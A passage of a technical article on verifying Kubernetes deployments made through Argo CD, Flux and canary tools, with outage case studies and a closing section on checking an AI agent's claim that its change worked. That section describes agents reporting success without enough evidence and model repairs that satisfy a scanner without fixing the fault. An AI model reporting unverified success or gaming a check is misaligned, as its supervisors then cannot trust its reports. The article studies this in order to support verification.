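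iximiuz Labs' *The Service that routes to nothing* is an exercise built on this fault. The Pods are running without restarts, the Service has the correct port and its name resolves, but every request times out because of one wrong character.

Two commands from Kubernetes' *Debug Pods* find it:

```text
kubectl get endpointslices -l kubernetes.io/service-name=checkout
kubectl get pods --selector=app=chekout
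```

The first lists the addresses behind the Service, and there should be six. The second uses the Service's exact selector, and here it returns no Pods.

The list of addresses can also look right when the Service sends traffic to the wrong port. The probe has its own port setting, so it would still pass. A request sent through the Service from another Pod in the cluster tests both the selector and the port.

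### A valid value that is wrong

Kubernetes checks the form of a manifest, not whether its values suit the application. It checks little in a ConfigMap, where values are plain text and keys can be almost anything. If the agent writes `pool_szie`, the misspelled key is in both Git and the cluster, so the ConfigMap is Synced, but checkout may silently use a default pool size. A misspelled field in a Deployment would at least leave the Application OutOfSync. When a Pod loads a whole ConfigMap as environment variables, Kubernetes also skips any key that isn't a valid variable name and starts the Pod anyway.

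A wrong database address may produce no errors. Suppose the agent points checkout at the shop's test database, which has the same tables. Customers get confirmations and the error rate is zero, but their orders are saved in the test database. Somebody would have to place a test order and look for it in the production database to catch the mistake.

With a wrong password, new connections fail and the logs contain authentication errors. If somebody changes the password in the database but not in checkout's settings, connections that are already open may keep working, and the errors start only when checkout opens new ones, which can be hours later.

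Readiness probes also pass despite an expired certificate or a redirect to the wrong host, which customers would notice immediately. According to Kubernetes, the kubelet doesn't verify the certificate when it sends an HTTPS probe. If the application redirects the probe to a different host, the kubelet doesn't follow the redirect and counts the probe as a success, but it records a `ProbeWarning` event that an agent can look for. An ordinary HTTPS request to checkout's public address, with certificate verification on, would reveal both mistakes.

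### An image tag with new content

A tag such as 1.8.3 is a name that a registry, the server that stores images, attaches to particular content. Unless the registry blocks it, someone can rebuild checkout and push different content under the same tag. Git and the Deployment's spec don't change, so the Application stays Synced and no rollout starts.

By default, a machine that already has an image with this tag reuses its copy, while a machine without one downloads the new content. Five Pods could therefore be running Tuesday's build while a sixth, on a new machine, runs Thursday's. The Deployment's status shows all six as up to date because they come from the same template.

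This can defeat an agent's own repair. If the agent fixes a bug, pushes the result as 1.8.3 again and restarts the Pods, they may start with the old copy. Each Pod's status has an `imageID` field, which normally includes a digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's content. The agent can compare it with the digest of the build it meant to deploy:

```text
kubectl get pods -l app=checkout \
  -o custom-columns='POD:.metadata.name,IMAGE:.status.containerStatuses[*].imageID'
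```

Naming the image by its digest in the manifest prevents the problem, since new content then requires a new commit.

### A network rule that blocks only customers

A NetworkPolicy is a Kubernetes object that restricts which Pods and addresses may exchange traffic. Suppose the agent adds one that admits requests to checkout only from Pods labeled `app: storefront`, but the shop's web front end is labeled `app: web`. The front end can no longer reach checkout. The kubelet's probes still can, because they come from the machine that checkout's Pod runs on, and Kubernetes always allows traffic between a Pod and its machine.

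Argo CD's documentation lists no built-in health check for network policies, so an application can be Synced and Healthy while a policy blocks traffic it needs. A firewall rule managed by Terraform can also block that traffic outside the cluster, even though Terraform prints "Apply complete".

The test request has to come from the same place as real requests, here a front-end Pod or a customer's network. Engineers often test a Pod from their own computers with `kubectl port-forward`. That traffic also goes through the kubelet, so the test can succeed while the policy blocks every customer.

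### A dependency that fails

Checkout can't take a payment if its card payment provider is offline. The provider's servers aren't part of the Application, and a probe that tests only checkout's process doesn't contact them.

GitHub (2026) describes such a failure in Copilot, its AI coding assistant, on 27 August 2026. Copilot offers several AI models, and an outside provider runs one of them, Kimi K3. When that provider had trouble, more than half of Kimi K3 requests failed at the peak, while requests for other models worked. Copilot's overall error rate would have understated the problem for Kimi K3 users, so it helps to count errors separately for each dependency.

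An agent that finds errors just after its deployment may blame the wrong cause. During checkout's rollout, old and new Pods run side by side. If both fail equally often, the new image is probably not the cause, though a setting or database the Pods share could be.

### Faults that need load or time

Some faults are present when the rollout finishes but have no effect until conditions change. Checkout's oversized pools are one example. Memory leaks and expiring credentials are others, and they may take days to cause problems.

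At Microsoft, the failure came much longer after the change. In July 2026 the company installed a fix on the gateway servers that carry Microsoft 365's traffic. The fix contained a defect, but it was rolled out to every region over several weeks and then ran without trouble for more than three months, according to Microsoft's Charles Lamanna, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Teams moved its traffic onto these gateways about 15 hours before the outage of 12 November. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateways' capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. Under the extra load, the defect made servers stop responding.

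The remaining servers then had to take over the failed servers' work. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80 per cent were unresponsive in less than two hours and that the disruption lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft had run load tests, but with different traffic and weaker machines, and the defect was worse on machines with more processor cores. Its normal rollback tools couldn't quickly undo a change that was months old.

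A check run straight after the July deployment could not have relied on production traffic to expose this defect. A load test on the newer hardware with the right traffic might have exposed it. The equivalent test for checkout is easier to design, because the agent can calculate in advance that six pools of 50 total 300, which exceeds 200.

### Why readiness probes shouldn't test everything

One remedy is a stricter probe that also checks essential back-end services, as the Kubernetes documentation suggests. This helps during a rollout. If the agent gives checkout a wrong database password and the probe runs a database query, the new Pods never become ready. The rollout stops while the old Pods keep serving customers, and Argo CD eventually reports Degraded. With the weak probe, Kubernetes would replace every working Pod with one that can't take a payment.

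A readiness probe that checks the database can cause an outage later, because it runs for as long as the container does and all six Pods share one database. If each probe opens its own connection, the database may refuse them all on Friday evening, when it is full. Kubernetes removes a Pod from the Service after three failures in a row, and it could remove all six at nearly the same time. No request would then reach checkout, whereas with the weak probe, customers' requests still had 200 of the 270 connections they needed. A slow database has the same effect if it takes longer than one second to reply, which is the probe's default time limit.

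Cloudsoft, a software company, describes this happening to an application behind an AWS load balancer. The health check needed a reply from the database. Under very heavy load the database slowed, the checks timed out, and the load balancer removed the application's servers. The application was then completely unavailable for a few minutes, the database's load dropped to zero, the checks passed again, and the cycle restarted. Nobody got an alert, because the alert required 15 minutes of downtime and each cycle was shorter. In Kubernetes, a similar cycle could make Argo CD alternate between Progressing and Healthy, and an agent that looked at the right moment would find checkout Healthy.

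Health checks can also spread a failure that starts in only a few Pods. *Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks* (Nolan, 2022) explains how this "Laser of Death" works. Suppose six Pods share 480 requests a second, 80 each, and any Pod that gets more than 90 becomes too slow to pass its probe. If one Pod drops out, the other five get 96 each and start to fail too, and each failure increases the load on the rest.

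Envoy, a program that distributes traffic, has a safeguard called panic routing, which ignores health checks and sends requests to all servers if the share of healthy ones falls below a threshold. A standard Kubernetes Service has no such threshold.

Restarting containers is even riskier. Kubernetes uses a liveness probe to decide whether to restart a container, and testing the database in that probe doesn't help because a restart can't repair the database. Nolan points out that new instances start without cached data or open connections, so they can handle less traffic than the ones they replace, and starting them puts load on other systems.

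Engineers who have seen Kubernetes' suggestion go wrong disagree with it, and which side is right depends largely on whether the Pods share the dependency. If one Pod has lost its connection and the other five work, removing it helps customers. But if all six have lost the same database, removing them only replaces one error with another and also stops requests that didn't need the database. AWS also warns about "soft" dependencies, which an application can do without. For example, if checkout's probe tested the loyalty points service, a failure there would stop payments.

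A possible compromise is to test the database only at startup, using a Kubernetes startup probe, which stops running once it succeeds. A new Pod with a wrong password would fail the probe and stall the rollout, but a later database failure wouldn't remove the running Pods. However, a Pod that restarts during a database outage can't return until the outage ends. Even this probe would have passed on Tuesday afternoon, when checkout needed 48 connections and the database had 152 to spare.

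### Outages after changes that worked as intended

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces it to a change in database permissions:

1. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare deployed a change that let database users see descriptions of more of the tables they could already use. It did this correctly.
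2. Every five minutes, another program queried those descriptions to build a configuration file for detecting bots. Its query didn't specify a database, so it now returned duplicate rows.
3. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits that a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated traffic. The new file had more than 200, which was the limit in the software that handles customers' traffic.
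4. Cloudflare distributed the file to its whole network. The software crashed when it read the file, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

The fault appeared in a program that nobody had edited. Prince dates the start of the failures to 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline, which lists the status at 11:05 as "Normal", so a check in the first 15 minutes would have found nothing wrong. The timeline doesn't include the deployment system's output, but a comparison of desired and live permissions would have found no difference on the database servers that had received the change.

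Even after the failures began, a single check could have passed, because the network kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database cluster had the new permissions at first, so good files alternated with bad ones. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no error pages, but their requests all received a bot score of zero, so those who blocked bots turned away real visitors. A check that counted only server errors would have missed this.

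Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. On 5 December another configuration change caused failures for 28 per cent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that both changes went out instantly to data centres in hundreds of cities, without the gradual release Cloudflare used for software. Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration gradually, monitors the network's health and reverts a change that causes problems.

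On 6 August 2026, a routine deployment to GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for developers, caused an outage even though the new version had no fault. The rollout briefly reduced the number of running Pods at one site, so traffic moved to other sites that were already close to their limits and overloaded them. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. GitHub doesn't report what its deployment system showed.

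GitHub's engineers rolled the deployment back and confirmed that its contents weren't the cause. To recover, they had to add capacity, reduce incoming work and fix a bug that made the backlog grow. An agent that only rolled back would have left the service overloaded. GitHub now plans to avoid reducing capacity during such rollouts. Setting `maxUnavailable` to 0 would do this for checkout, because Kubernetes would then wait for a new Pod to become available before removing an old one.

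## Tests of behaviour after a deployment

A behavioural test checks what an application does for its users. For a checkout service, the simplest test places an order and checks whether the payment goes through. Such a test can find faults even when Argo CD, Flux and Terraform all report success, but only if it resembles real use and sends enough requests to trigger the fault.

### A smoke test at the end of a sync

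A smoke test is a short check that an application's main functions work at all. With Argo CD, a team can run one as a PostSync hook, which starts once the ordinary objects are healthy. This Job places one test order:

```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: checkout-smoke-test
  annotations:
    argocd.argoproj.io/hook: PostSync
spec:
  backoffLimit: 0
  template:
    spec:
      restartPolicy: Never
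      containers:
        - name: test
          image: curlimages/curl
          command: [curl, --fail, --max-time, "5",
                    --data, "basket=test", "http://checkout/payments"]
```

Without `--fail`, curl exits with code 0 even if checkout returns an HTTP 500 error, so Argo CD would count the hook as successful. Setting `backoffLimit` to 0 stops Kubernetes from repeating a failed test. Argo CD's example of a PostSync hook, a Job that sends a chat message, has a limit of 2, which allows three attempts. If half of all payments failed, a test with that limit would pass seven times out of eight.

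Sending one test order through the Service would expose the misspelled selector from the previous section, and probably a wrong database password. But customers are already using the new version by the time this test runs.

### Requests from outside the cluster

The Job's request starts inside the cluster, so it bypasses the public address, the certificate and the outer firewall. A synthetic request, which imitates a customer's, can test all three if it comes from another network. The test should also look up the order it placed in the production database, in case checkout is using the wrong database.

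A monitoring service can send such a request every minute, so the test continues after the sync has finished and can detect a certificate that expires next month.

### How many requests a test needs

If a fault makes a proportion p of requests fail, and requests fail independently of each other, the chance that n requests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test of 20 requests therefore has about a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of missing a fault that makes 2 per cent of requests fail.

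The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which the test would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Requests, all successful | Chance of this result if 2% of requests fail | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
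|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 14% |
| 100 | 13% | 3% |
| 150 | 5% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 0 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 requests. A shop that handles one payment a minute needs 50 hours to collect that many, or about six weeks if only 5 per cent of its payments go to the new version.

Test requests often aren't independent. Suppose one of checkout's six Pods is broken. Kubernetes normally chooses a Pod for each connection, so a test that sends every request over one connection reaches only one Pod. It misses the fault five times out of six, whether it sends 20 requests or 3,000. With a new connection for each request, 20 requests would miss the broken Pod only about 3 per cent of the time. Repeating the same order has a similar limit, since 3,000 copies of an order without a discount code don't test discount codes.

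The formula also works only if customers later see the same failure rate as the test did. A memory leak may cause no failures in the first hour, and checkout's database doesn't refuse connections on a quiet afternoon. Sending more requests at the same load wouldn't expose either fault.

### Comparing error rates and latency before and after

Nearly all services have some errors. If 0.1 per cent of checkout's requests already failed before the change, a test that required 3,000 successes in a row would reject an equally good new version 95 per cent of the time. Comparing the error rates before and after the change avoids this problem, but a small difference can be due to chance. For example, if 5 of 1,000 requests failed before the change and 10 of 1,000 failed after it, the true rate might not have changed. Even with an unchanged rate, 10 or more of the 15 failures would fall after the change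 about 15 per cent of the time. With 50 and 100 failures in 10,000 requests each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

An average is not enough to judge latency, the time a request takes. If 98 per cent of payments take 0.1 seconds and 2 per cent take 10 seconds, the average is only about 0.3 seconds. The 99th percentile (P99), the time within which 99 per cent of requests finish, is 10 seconds, which reveals the slow payments.

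The two periods should also have similar traffic. Comparing Friday evening with Tuesday afternoon would mostly measure the difference in load, so Friday evening should be compared with earlier Friday evenings. Even then, a sale or a colleague's change can distort the result.

### Gradual release with Argo Rollouts

A gradual release removes most of these differences because the old and new versions run side by side. The new version, called the canary, gets a small share of the traffic at first and a larger share if the measurements are good.

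Argo Rollouts is a Kubernetes add-on that replaces a Deployment with an object called a Rollout. In an example from Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, the canary's share rises by 20 percentage points every 10 minutes. Once the share reaches 40 per cent, Argo Rollouts starts an analysis in the background. Adapted to checkout, the metric looks like this:

```yaml
metrics:
  - name: checkout-success
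    provider:
      prometheus:
        address: http://prometheus.shop.example:9090
        query: |
          sum(irate(istio_requests_total{destination_service=~"checkout.*",
            reporter="source", response_code!~"5.*"}[5m]))
          /
          sum(irate(istio_requests_total{destination_service=~"checkout.*",
            reporter="source"}[5m]))
    failureLimit: 3
    successCondition: result[0] >= 0.95
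    interval: 5m
```

Argo Rollouts queries Prometheus, a monitoring system, every five minutes for the share of requests that didn't end in a server error. It records a result below 95 per cent as a failed measurement.

The documentation is inconsistent about `failureLimit: 3`. It describes the analysis as failing after three failed measurements, but also defines the limit as the maximum number of failures allowed. The default of 0 allows no failures, which suggests that with a limit of 3 the fourth failure ends the analysis. In the example, the fourth measurement comes 25 minutes after the rollout began, when the canary already has 60 per cent of the traffic. An analysis can instead run as its own step, in which case the canary's share of traffic stays the same until the analysis finishes.

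If an Argo Rollouts analysis succeeds, the rollout continues. If it fails, Argo Rollouts aborts the rollout and sends all traffic back to the old version. If it is inconclusive, the rollout pauses until somebody resumes or aborts it. For example, if at least 90 per cent counts as success and less than 50 per cent counts as failure, a result of 70 per cent is inconclusive. Argo CD marks an Application with a paused Rollout as Suspended, so an agent that waits for Healthy will wait until somebody decides.

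The example query is weak evidence that checkout works. It combines requests to both versions, so if the canary gets 40 per cent of the traffic and fails 10 per cent of its requests, the combined success rate is still 96 per cent and the measurement passes. Filtering by the canary's Pod template hash, which Argo Rollouts can insert into a query, fixes this. The query also uses Prometheus's `irate` function, which reads only the last two data points in the five-minute window and can miss an earlier burst of errors. The `rate` function covers the whole window. Finally, the query counts every response outside the 500 range as a success, including a "not found" page, and a request may not get a 500 code if the customer's browser gives up waiting.

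Another example in the same documentation sets the maximum error rate at 0.95, so an agent that copied it would have a test that passes even when 95 per cent of requests fail.

Argo Rollouts can also compare measurements from the two versions instead of checking them against fixed thresholds. It does this through Kayenta, a canary analysis service that uses the Mann–Whitney statistical test to check whether one version's values tend to be higher than the other's.

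With the blue-green strategy, Argo Rollouts starts the whole new version beside the old one and then switches all traffic at once. It can run smoke tests before the switch, so customers never reach a version that fails the tests, as they can with a PostSync hook. The tests can run in a Job, which passes if it exits with code 0, according to Argo Rollouts' *Job Metrics*.

### What an abort leaves behind

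Argo Rollouts doesn't write to Git. After an abort, Git and the Rollout's spec still name the new version, while the Pods that serve customers run the old one. Argo CD finds no difference between Git and the spec, so it takes no action.

Suppose the agent releases checkout 1.9.0 in this way and the analysis fails:

| | After the abort | After somebody reverts the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Image in Git | 1.9.0 | 1.8.3 |
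| Image in the Rollout's spec | 1.9.0 | 1.8.3 |
| Version that customers use | 1.8.3 | 1.8.3 |
| Sync status and revision | Synced, agent's commit | Synced, reverting commit |
| Health status | Degraded | Healthy |

After the abort, the operation phase can also be Succeeded if the sync had no later wave or hook to wait for. An agent that checked the live spec would still find 1.9.0. Only the health status and the running Pods show that the release failed.

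The old version is serving customers here, so the Degraded status doesn't mean that they have a problem. However, the abort isn't a complete reversal. Argo Rollouts' *Rollouts Abort* warns that the Rollout will try the new version again if it leaves the aborted state. An agent that retries the rollout to clear the Degraded status would therefore send customers back to the version that failed.

The old version may also need something that the sync has deleted. When teams rename the ConfigMap with every change, Argo Rollouts' *Best Practices* suggests the `PruneLast` option to keep the old ConfigMap until the rollout has succeeded. A user who did this reports in the GitHub discussion *ArgoRollout & ArgoCd* that Argo CD still deleted the old ConfigMap after a failed analysis, and Pods of the old version couldn't start. An abort also doesn't undo database migrations or Terraform changes.

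### Gradual release with Flagger

Flagger, part of the Flux project, uses a custom resource called a Canary. For a target Deployment named `checkout`, Flagger creates a second Deployment, `checkout-primary`, for the stable version and scales `checkout` to zero Pods between releases. In an example from Flagger's *How it works*, the analysis has an `interval` of one minute, a `stepWeight` of 5 and a `maxWeight` of 50. Its `threshold`, the number of failed checks that triggers a rollback, is 10.

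Every minute, Flagger checks that at least 99 per cent of the canary's requests ended without a server error and that the P99 latency is at most 500 milliseconds. If both checks pass, it raises the canary's share of traffic by 5 percentage points, up to 50 per cent. It then copies the new version to `checkout-primary`, waits for that rollout to finish and sends all traffic there.

Flagger's *Deployment Strategies* gives the minimum time to promotion as the interval × `maxWeight` ÷ `stepWeight`, which is 10 minutes here. If the checks keep failing, rollback takes the interval × `threshold`, also 10 minutes. Flagger doesn't raise the new version's share of traffic after a failed check, so a version that is broken from the start stays at 5 per cent. In the Argo Rollouts example, the share keeps rising while the background analysis records failures.

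Flagger also starts an analysis when somebody edits a ConfigMap or Secret that the Pods use, such as the one with the agent's pool size, and keeps a separate copy of it for the stable version. Argo Rollouts, like a Deployment, doesn't react to such an edit.

After a rollback, Git and the `checkout` Deployment still specify the new version, but Argo CD reports the Deployment as Healthy because it is scaled to zero Pods. A successful release also scales it to zero, so the agent has to check `checkout-primary` or the Canary resource to tell whether the release succeeded. If the canary failed, the resource's Promoted condition is False and its last applied spec differs from its last promoted spec. Flux's general health rules don't check the Promoted condition, so a Kustomization can be Ready after a failed canary unless someone adds a suitable health expression.

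The Promoted condition can be out of date too. Just after a push, it may still be True for the previous release, so Flagger's example script first waits for the status Progressing. The script then allows only 5 minutes for promotion, but the analysis above takes at least 10, so an agent that copied both the script and the analysis settings would report a timeout on a release that was going well.

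Flagger can also mirror traffic by sending a copy of each request to the canary and discarding the canary's response. This is safe only for requests that can run twice without harm, since mirroring checkout's payment requests, for example, could charge customers twice.

### Missing measurements that count as a pass

A query can return nothing because the new version has had no traffic, the monitoring system is behind, or a label in the query is misspelled. Argo Rollouts' `initialDelay` setting gives measurements time to arrive, but the outcome without data depends on how somebody wrote the condition. Its documentation includes these cases:

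| Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Prometheus returns an empty list, and the condition is `len(result) == 0 \|\| result[0] >= 0.95` | Success |
| Prometheus returns an empty list, and the condition is `len(result) > 0 && result[0] >= 0.95` | Failure |
| The result is NaN ("not a number"), and the condition is `isNaN(result) \|\| result >= 0.95` | Success |
| Datadog, another monitoring service, returns nothing, and the condition is `default(result, 0) < 0.05` | Success |
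| An analysis step has a `count` of 0 | The analysis doesn't run |
| The analysis ends early, without exceeding its failure limit | Success |
| In a blue-green release, `autoPromotionSeconds` runs out before the analysis ends | Success, and traffic switches |

Accepting an empty result can be reasonable for a service that has no traffic at night, since a release at night would otherwise fail. But the analysis then has to distinguish "no errors found" from "no requests measured", which it can do with a second metric that requires a minimum number of requests.

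Under the rule for analyses that end early, Argo Rollouts can count a metric as successful even when none of its measurements succeeded. viv-ng's GitHub issue *Analysis Run Returns Successful Phase When All Measurement Phases Are Either Errored* reports a case from version 1.6.6 in which three measurements had errors and one failed. The result was still Successful, because the analysis had stopped early and one failure was within the limit of 2. Another issue, *Job Analysis Run never fails when the job image can't be pulled*, describes a test that never ran because Kubernetes couldn't download its image. After a while, Argo Rollouts counted the test as successful and promoted the canary.

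Flagger is stricter about missing data. In *Halt advancement no values found for kuma metric request-success-rate*, yashp24 (2024) posted a log in which Flagger found no values for the success rate and stopped raising the canary's share of traffic, and the release eventually failed. This behaviour would block a good release if the monitoring were broken, but it also stops Flagger from promoting a version without evidence.

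### Fastly's validation across its clusters

Fastly, which runs a network for delivering websites, has an internal platform of roughly 45 to 50 components on many Kubernetes clusters. Crespo Gravalos explains in *Reliable Deployments for Large Kubernetes Fleet* that the company had no way to coordinate releases across clusters and no automated validation. For each environment, engineers opened a pull request, merged it, and checked dashboards, logs, metrics and alerts by hand.

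Fastly added PostSync hooks that run three kinds of test:

- End-to-end tests written with Behave, a framework in which engineers describe each scenario in nearly plain English.
- A small Python tool that analyses metrics from Prometheus.
- For some services, simulated production traffic from Locust, a load-testing tool.

The company didn't use an existing canary tool because canaries are impractical for components such as ingress controllers and service meshes, which carry other applications' traffic. The Argo Rollouts documentation also advises against using the tool for such infrastructure.

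The tests alone didn't make Fastly's releases safe, because clusters weren't always updated in the intended order. Fastly relied on Argo CD's progressive syncs to update test clusters before production, but during an upgrade of the ingress controller, the production Application began to sync at the same time as the test one. According to Crespo Gravalos, the controller that manages progressive syncs couldn't wait for all the Applications in its group to be reconciled before continuing.

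Fastly then wrote its own command-line tool. For each Application in a group, the tool waits until the target revision is the intended one. It then skips the Application if its status is already Synced and Healthy, waits if a sync is running, and otherwise starts a sync and waits for Healthy. A workflow engine runs the tool on each environment in turn, with optional human approval and a waiting period, such as an hour in the test environment.

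Fastly reports no major problems with the new pipeline and says that Applications sync in the expected order. It gives no figures for faults caught, false alarms or time saved, so its account shows that the design is workable but not how well the tests detect faults. The skip rule may also fail when the target revision has changed but Argo CD hasn't yet compared it with the cluster. The Synced and Healthy statuses could then be left over from the previous release, and the tool would skip both the sync and its tests.

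### The test that checkout needed

None of the standard tests would have caught the fault in checkout on Tuesday afternoon. A smoke test needs one database connection, and 152 were free. Flagger's sample load test sends up to 1,200 requests a minute, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of about 0.25 per cent. But it sends only two requests at a time, so it would need only about two connections.

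A canary could have passed even on Friday evening, when checkout needs 270 connections and the database allows 200. The six old Pods keep their pools of 10 during the analysis, so together they can't open more than 60 connections. Assuming that there are enough new Pods for their share of the traffic, the numbers are:

| Share of traffic to the new version | Connections the new version needs | Connections the old version opens | Refused by the database |
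|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54 | 60 | 0 |
| 50% | 135 | 60 | 0 |
| 60% | 162 | 60 | 22 |
| 100% | 270 | 0 | 70 |

With Flagger's maximum share of 50 per cent, the two versions together need 195 connections, just within the limit. The new version would look better than the old one, whose requests are waiting for connections. The database would start refusing connections only during or after promotion. The Argo Rollouts example goes up to 80 per cent, so its later steps could expose the fault. But Argo Rollouts is meant for releases that take 15 to 20 minutes, or two hours at most, so a release that starts on Tuesday would finish before Friday's traffic arrives.

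The agent needed a load test that reproduced the original complaint, which was that payments time out when checkout is busy. If a payment holds its connection for one second, a load of 270 payments per second needs 270 connections. The test could run in four steps:

1. Set up a copy of checkout with six Pods, a database limit of 200 and a simulated card payment provider. Running the test in production could use up the connections that real customers need.
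2. Send 270 payments per second to the old configuration. If no payments time out, the test doesn't reproduce the complaint, and a pass after the change would prove little.
3. Apply the agent's change and repeat the same load for several minutes.
4. Compare the share of payments completed within, say, five seconds, and record how many connections are open.

The load tool should keep sending requests at the fixed rate without waiting for earlier replies. If it waited, it would slow down whenever checkout did, which would make the test easier.

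What the test in step 4 measures matters because the agent's change can turn timeouts into immediate errors. A test that counted only timeouts could show a large improvement while many payments still failed. Counting every payment that didn't finish in time, for whatever reason, would have exposed the fault before Friday.

Once the larger database is in place, the same test should pass. The shop can then compare payments on the next Friday evening with those on earlier Fridays at a similar load, to check that timeouts have also stopped for real customers.

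## Checking an AI agent's claim that its change worked

An agent reads a deployment's status through a tool, and many tools leave out fields that matter for verifying a change. The agent may therefore report that checkout works without having read enough to know. Its supervisor needs to know what the agent read and whether evidence outside the agent's control supports the report.

### How agents read a status

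Most agents use the command line. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems, and 60 to 72 per cent of the agents' tool calls were read-only `kubectl` commands. About 87 per cent of these reads were `kubectl get` for objects or `kubectl logs` for container logs. Only 2 to 3 per cent of calls by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex were for monitoring data such as metrics. An agent that works this way is more likely to find a crashed Pod than a rising share of failed payments.

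By default, the `argocd` command gets its information from Argo CD's server through the API, according to Red Hat's *GitOps argocd CLI reference*. The command and the API return the same record, so their agreement isn't additional evidence.

Agents can also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. An MCP server offers an agent a set of tools with fixed inputs and outputs. The servers for Argo CD and Flux include these:

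| Tool | What it returns | What the agent still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Argo CD, `list_applications` | Each Application's sync status, health and summary | The phase and revision of the last operation |
| Argo CD, `get_application_resource_tree` | The tree of objects that belong to an Application | Whether customers' requests succeed |
| Flux, `get_kubernetes_resources` | An object's spec, conditions and events | Anything that the optional `fields` filter removed |
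| Flux, `get_kubernetes_logs` | Up to 100 log entries by default | Whether earlier entries contain errors |
| Flux, `reconcile_flux_resource` | Confirmation that a reconciliation was triggered | Whether the reconciliation succeeded |
| Flux, `diff_kubernetes_manifest` | The changes that a manifest would make to the cluster | Whether the application works with those changes |

The list of Argo CD tools comes from Glama's directory page *Argo CD MCP Server*. In the source code that Glama mirrors, the server trims the list of Applications to save tokens, so an agent that reads only this list can't detect a failed sync from the operation phase. According to pkgstats' *argocd mcp lite*, a third-party variant removes the operation history even when an agent asks for a single Application, unless the agent sets `compact=false`.

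An example in Flux Operator's *Flux MCP Server Tools* uses the `fields` filter to select the chart version and the Ready condition's message. The result includes "Helm upgrade succeeded", but not the condition's value or its observed generation. Just after a push, that message could still describe the previous release.

The log tool sets `truncated` to true if it leaves out any Pods or matching entries. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence that there were no errors, especially if the agent searched for the wrong word. The server also lets an agent switch to another cluster during a session, so the agent should record which cluster each result came from.

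Flux also publishes instructions for agents to check their manifests against a schema and fix any violations before showing them to the user. The schema covers only a manifest's form, so a manifest with wrong values can still pass.

### Valid edits that are wrong

Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, measured how often a valid edit is also a correct one. The study used 50 Terraform and 20 Kubernetes files, each with a known security fault. Three models tried to repair every file under three prompting methods, which made 630 runs. A repair passed if it met three conditions:

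1. The file was syntactically valid.
2. Checkov, a program that scans such files for security faults, no longer reported the original fault.
3. Checkov reported no new kind of fault.

All the Terraform repairs were syntactically valid, but only 32 to 50 per cent passed with a single attempt, depending on the model and prompt. In one case, a model that had to encrypt a server's disks turned off the server's public address instead, which looks like a security improvement but leaves the disks unencrypted.

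Kubernetes files were easier to repair. Both commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired all 20 with every method. The open model, Llama 4 Maverick, repaired 45 per cent with a plain prompt, and 5 per cent of the files it produced with another prompt were invalid.

When the models could see Checkov's results and try up to twice more, 68 to 92 per cent of the Terraform repairs passed. But Checkov also graded the final repairs, so some may have satisfied its rules without being good repairs. Chauhan deployed none of the files, and a repair that passes could still stop an application from working.

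An agent can also choose the right change and put it in the wrong place. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, gave two models the exact value to change in a Kubernetes manifest. There were 83 tasks, each repeated five times, for 415 runs per method and model. Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, got these results:

- When it rewrote the whole file, 97.6 per cent of the results were correct. On 6 of the 83 tasks, the same request sometimes gave a correct file and sometimes a damaged one.
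- When it wrote a diff, a list of the lines to change, strict software rejected nearly all of them, mostly because of wrong line numbers.
- GNU patch, a more tolerant program, applied 96.4 per cent of the diffs. It put 14 per cent of those in the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring setting, without reporting an error.

If a misplaced diff changed the replica count of another service, Argo CD would apply it and report Synced.

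Davineni instead has the model name only the object, the field and the new value, and about 150 lines of ordinary code replace that one value in the file. This worked in all 415 runs. About 80 of the tasks were in a single file, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The method doesn't check whether the new value is a good one, which Davineni leaves to the reviewer.

### Checking one fact in two ways

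An agent's tools can return wrong information without an error. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RIVA*, using AIOpsLab, a set of operations tasks for agents. When they made either the log-reading or the metrics-reading tool return an empty result, an ordinary agent solved 27.3 per cent of the tasks on average.

RIVA uses two agents. One chooses which property of the system to check and judges the results, and the other finds a way to check it. The first agent may reach a conclusion only after a set number of different tool calls have tested the same property.

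| Agent | All tools correct | Log tool returns nothing | Metrics tool returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one call per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two different calls | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three different calls | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's improvement with working tools to dividing the work between two agents. But the one-call version also has two agents and did no better than the ordinary agent, so the second check probably matters more. RIVA never finished with three calls, because AIOpsLab doesn't offer three different ways to check the same property. The study used one model and ran each task five times. The two-call version scored higher with a broken tool than with working ones, which suggests that chance affected the figures.

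For checkout, the second check should use a different source from the first. To confirm the connection limit, an agent could compare the value AWS reports with the output of `SHOW max_connections` in the database. A rule that requires two checks also has to allow for cases where only one exists. The agent should then report the result as "undetermined" instead of searching endlessly for a second check.

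### How benchmarks decide that a fault is fixed

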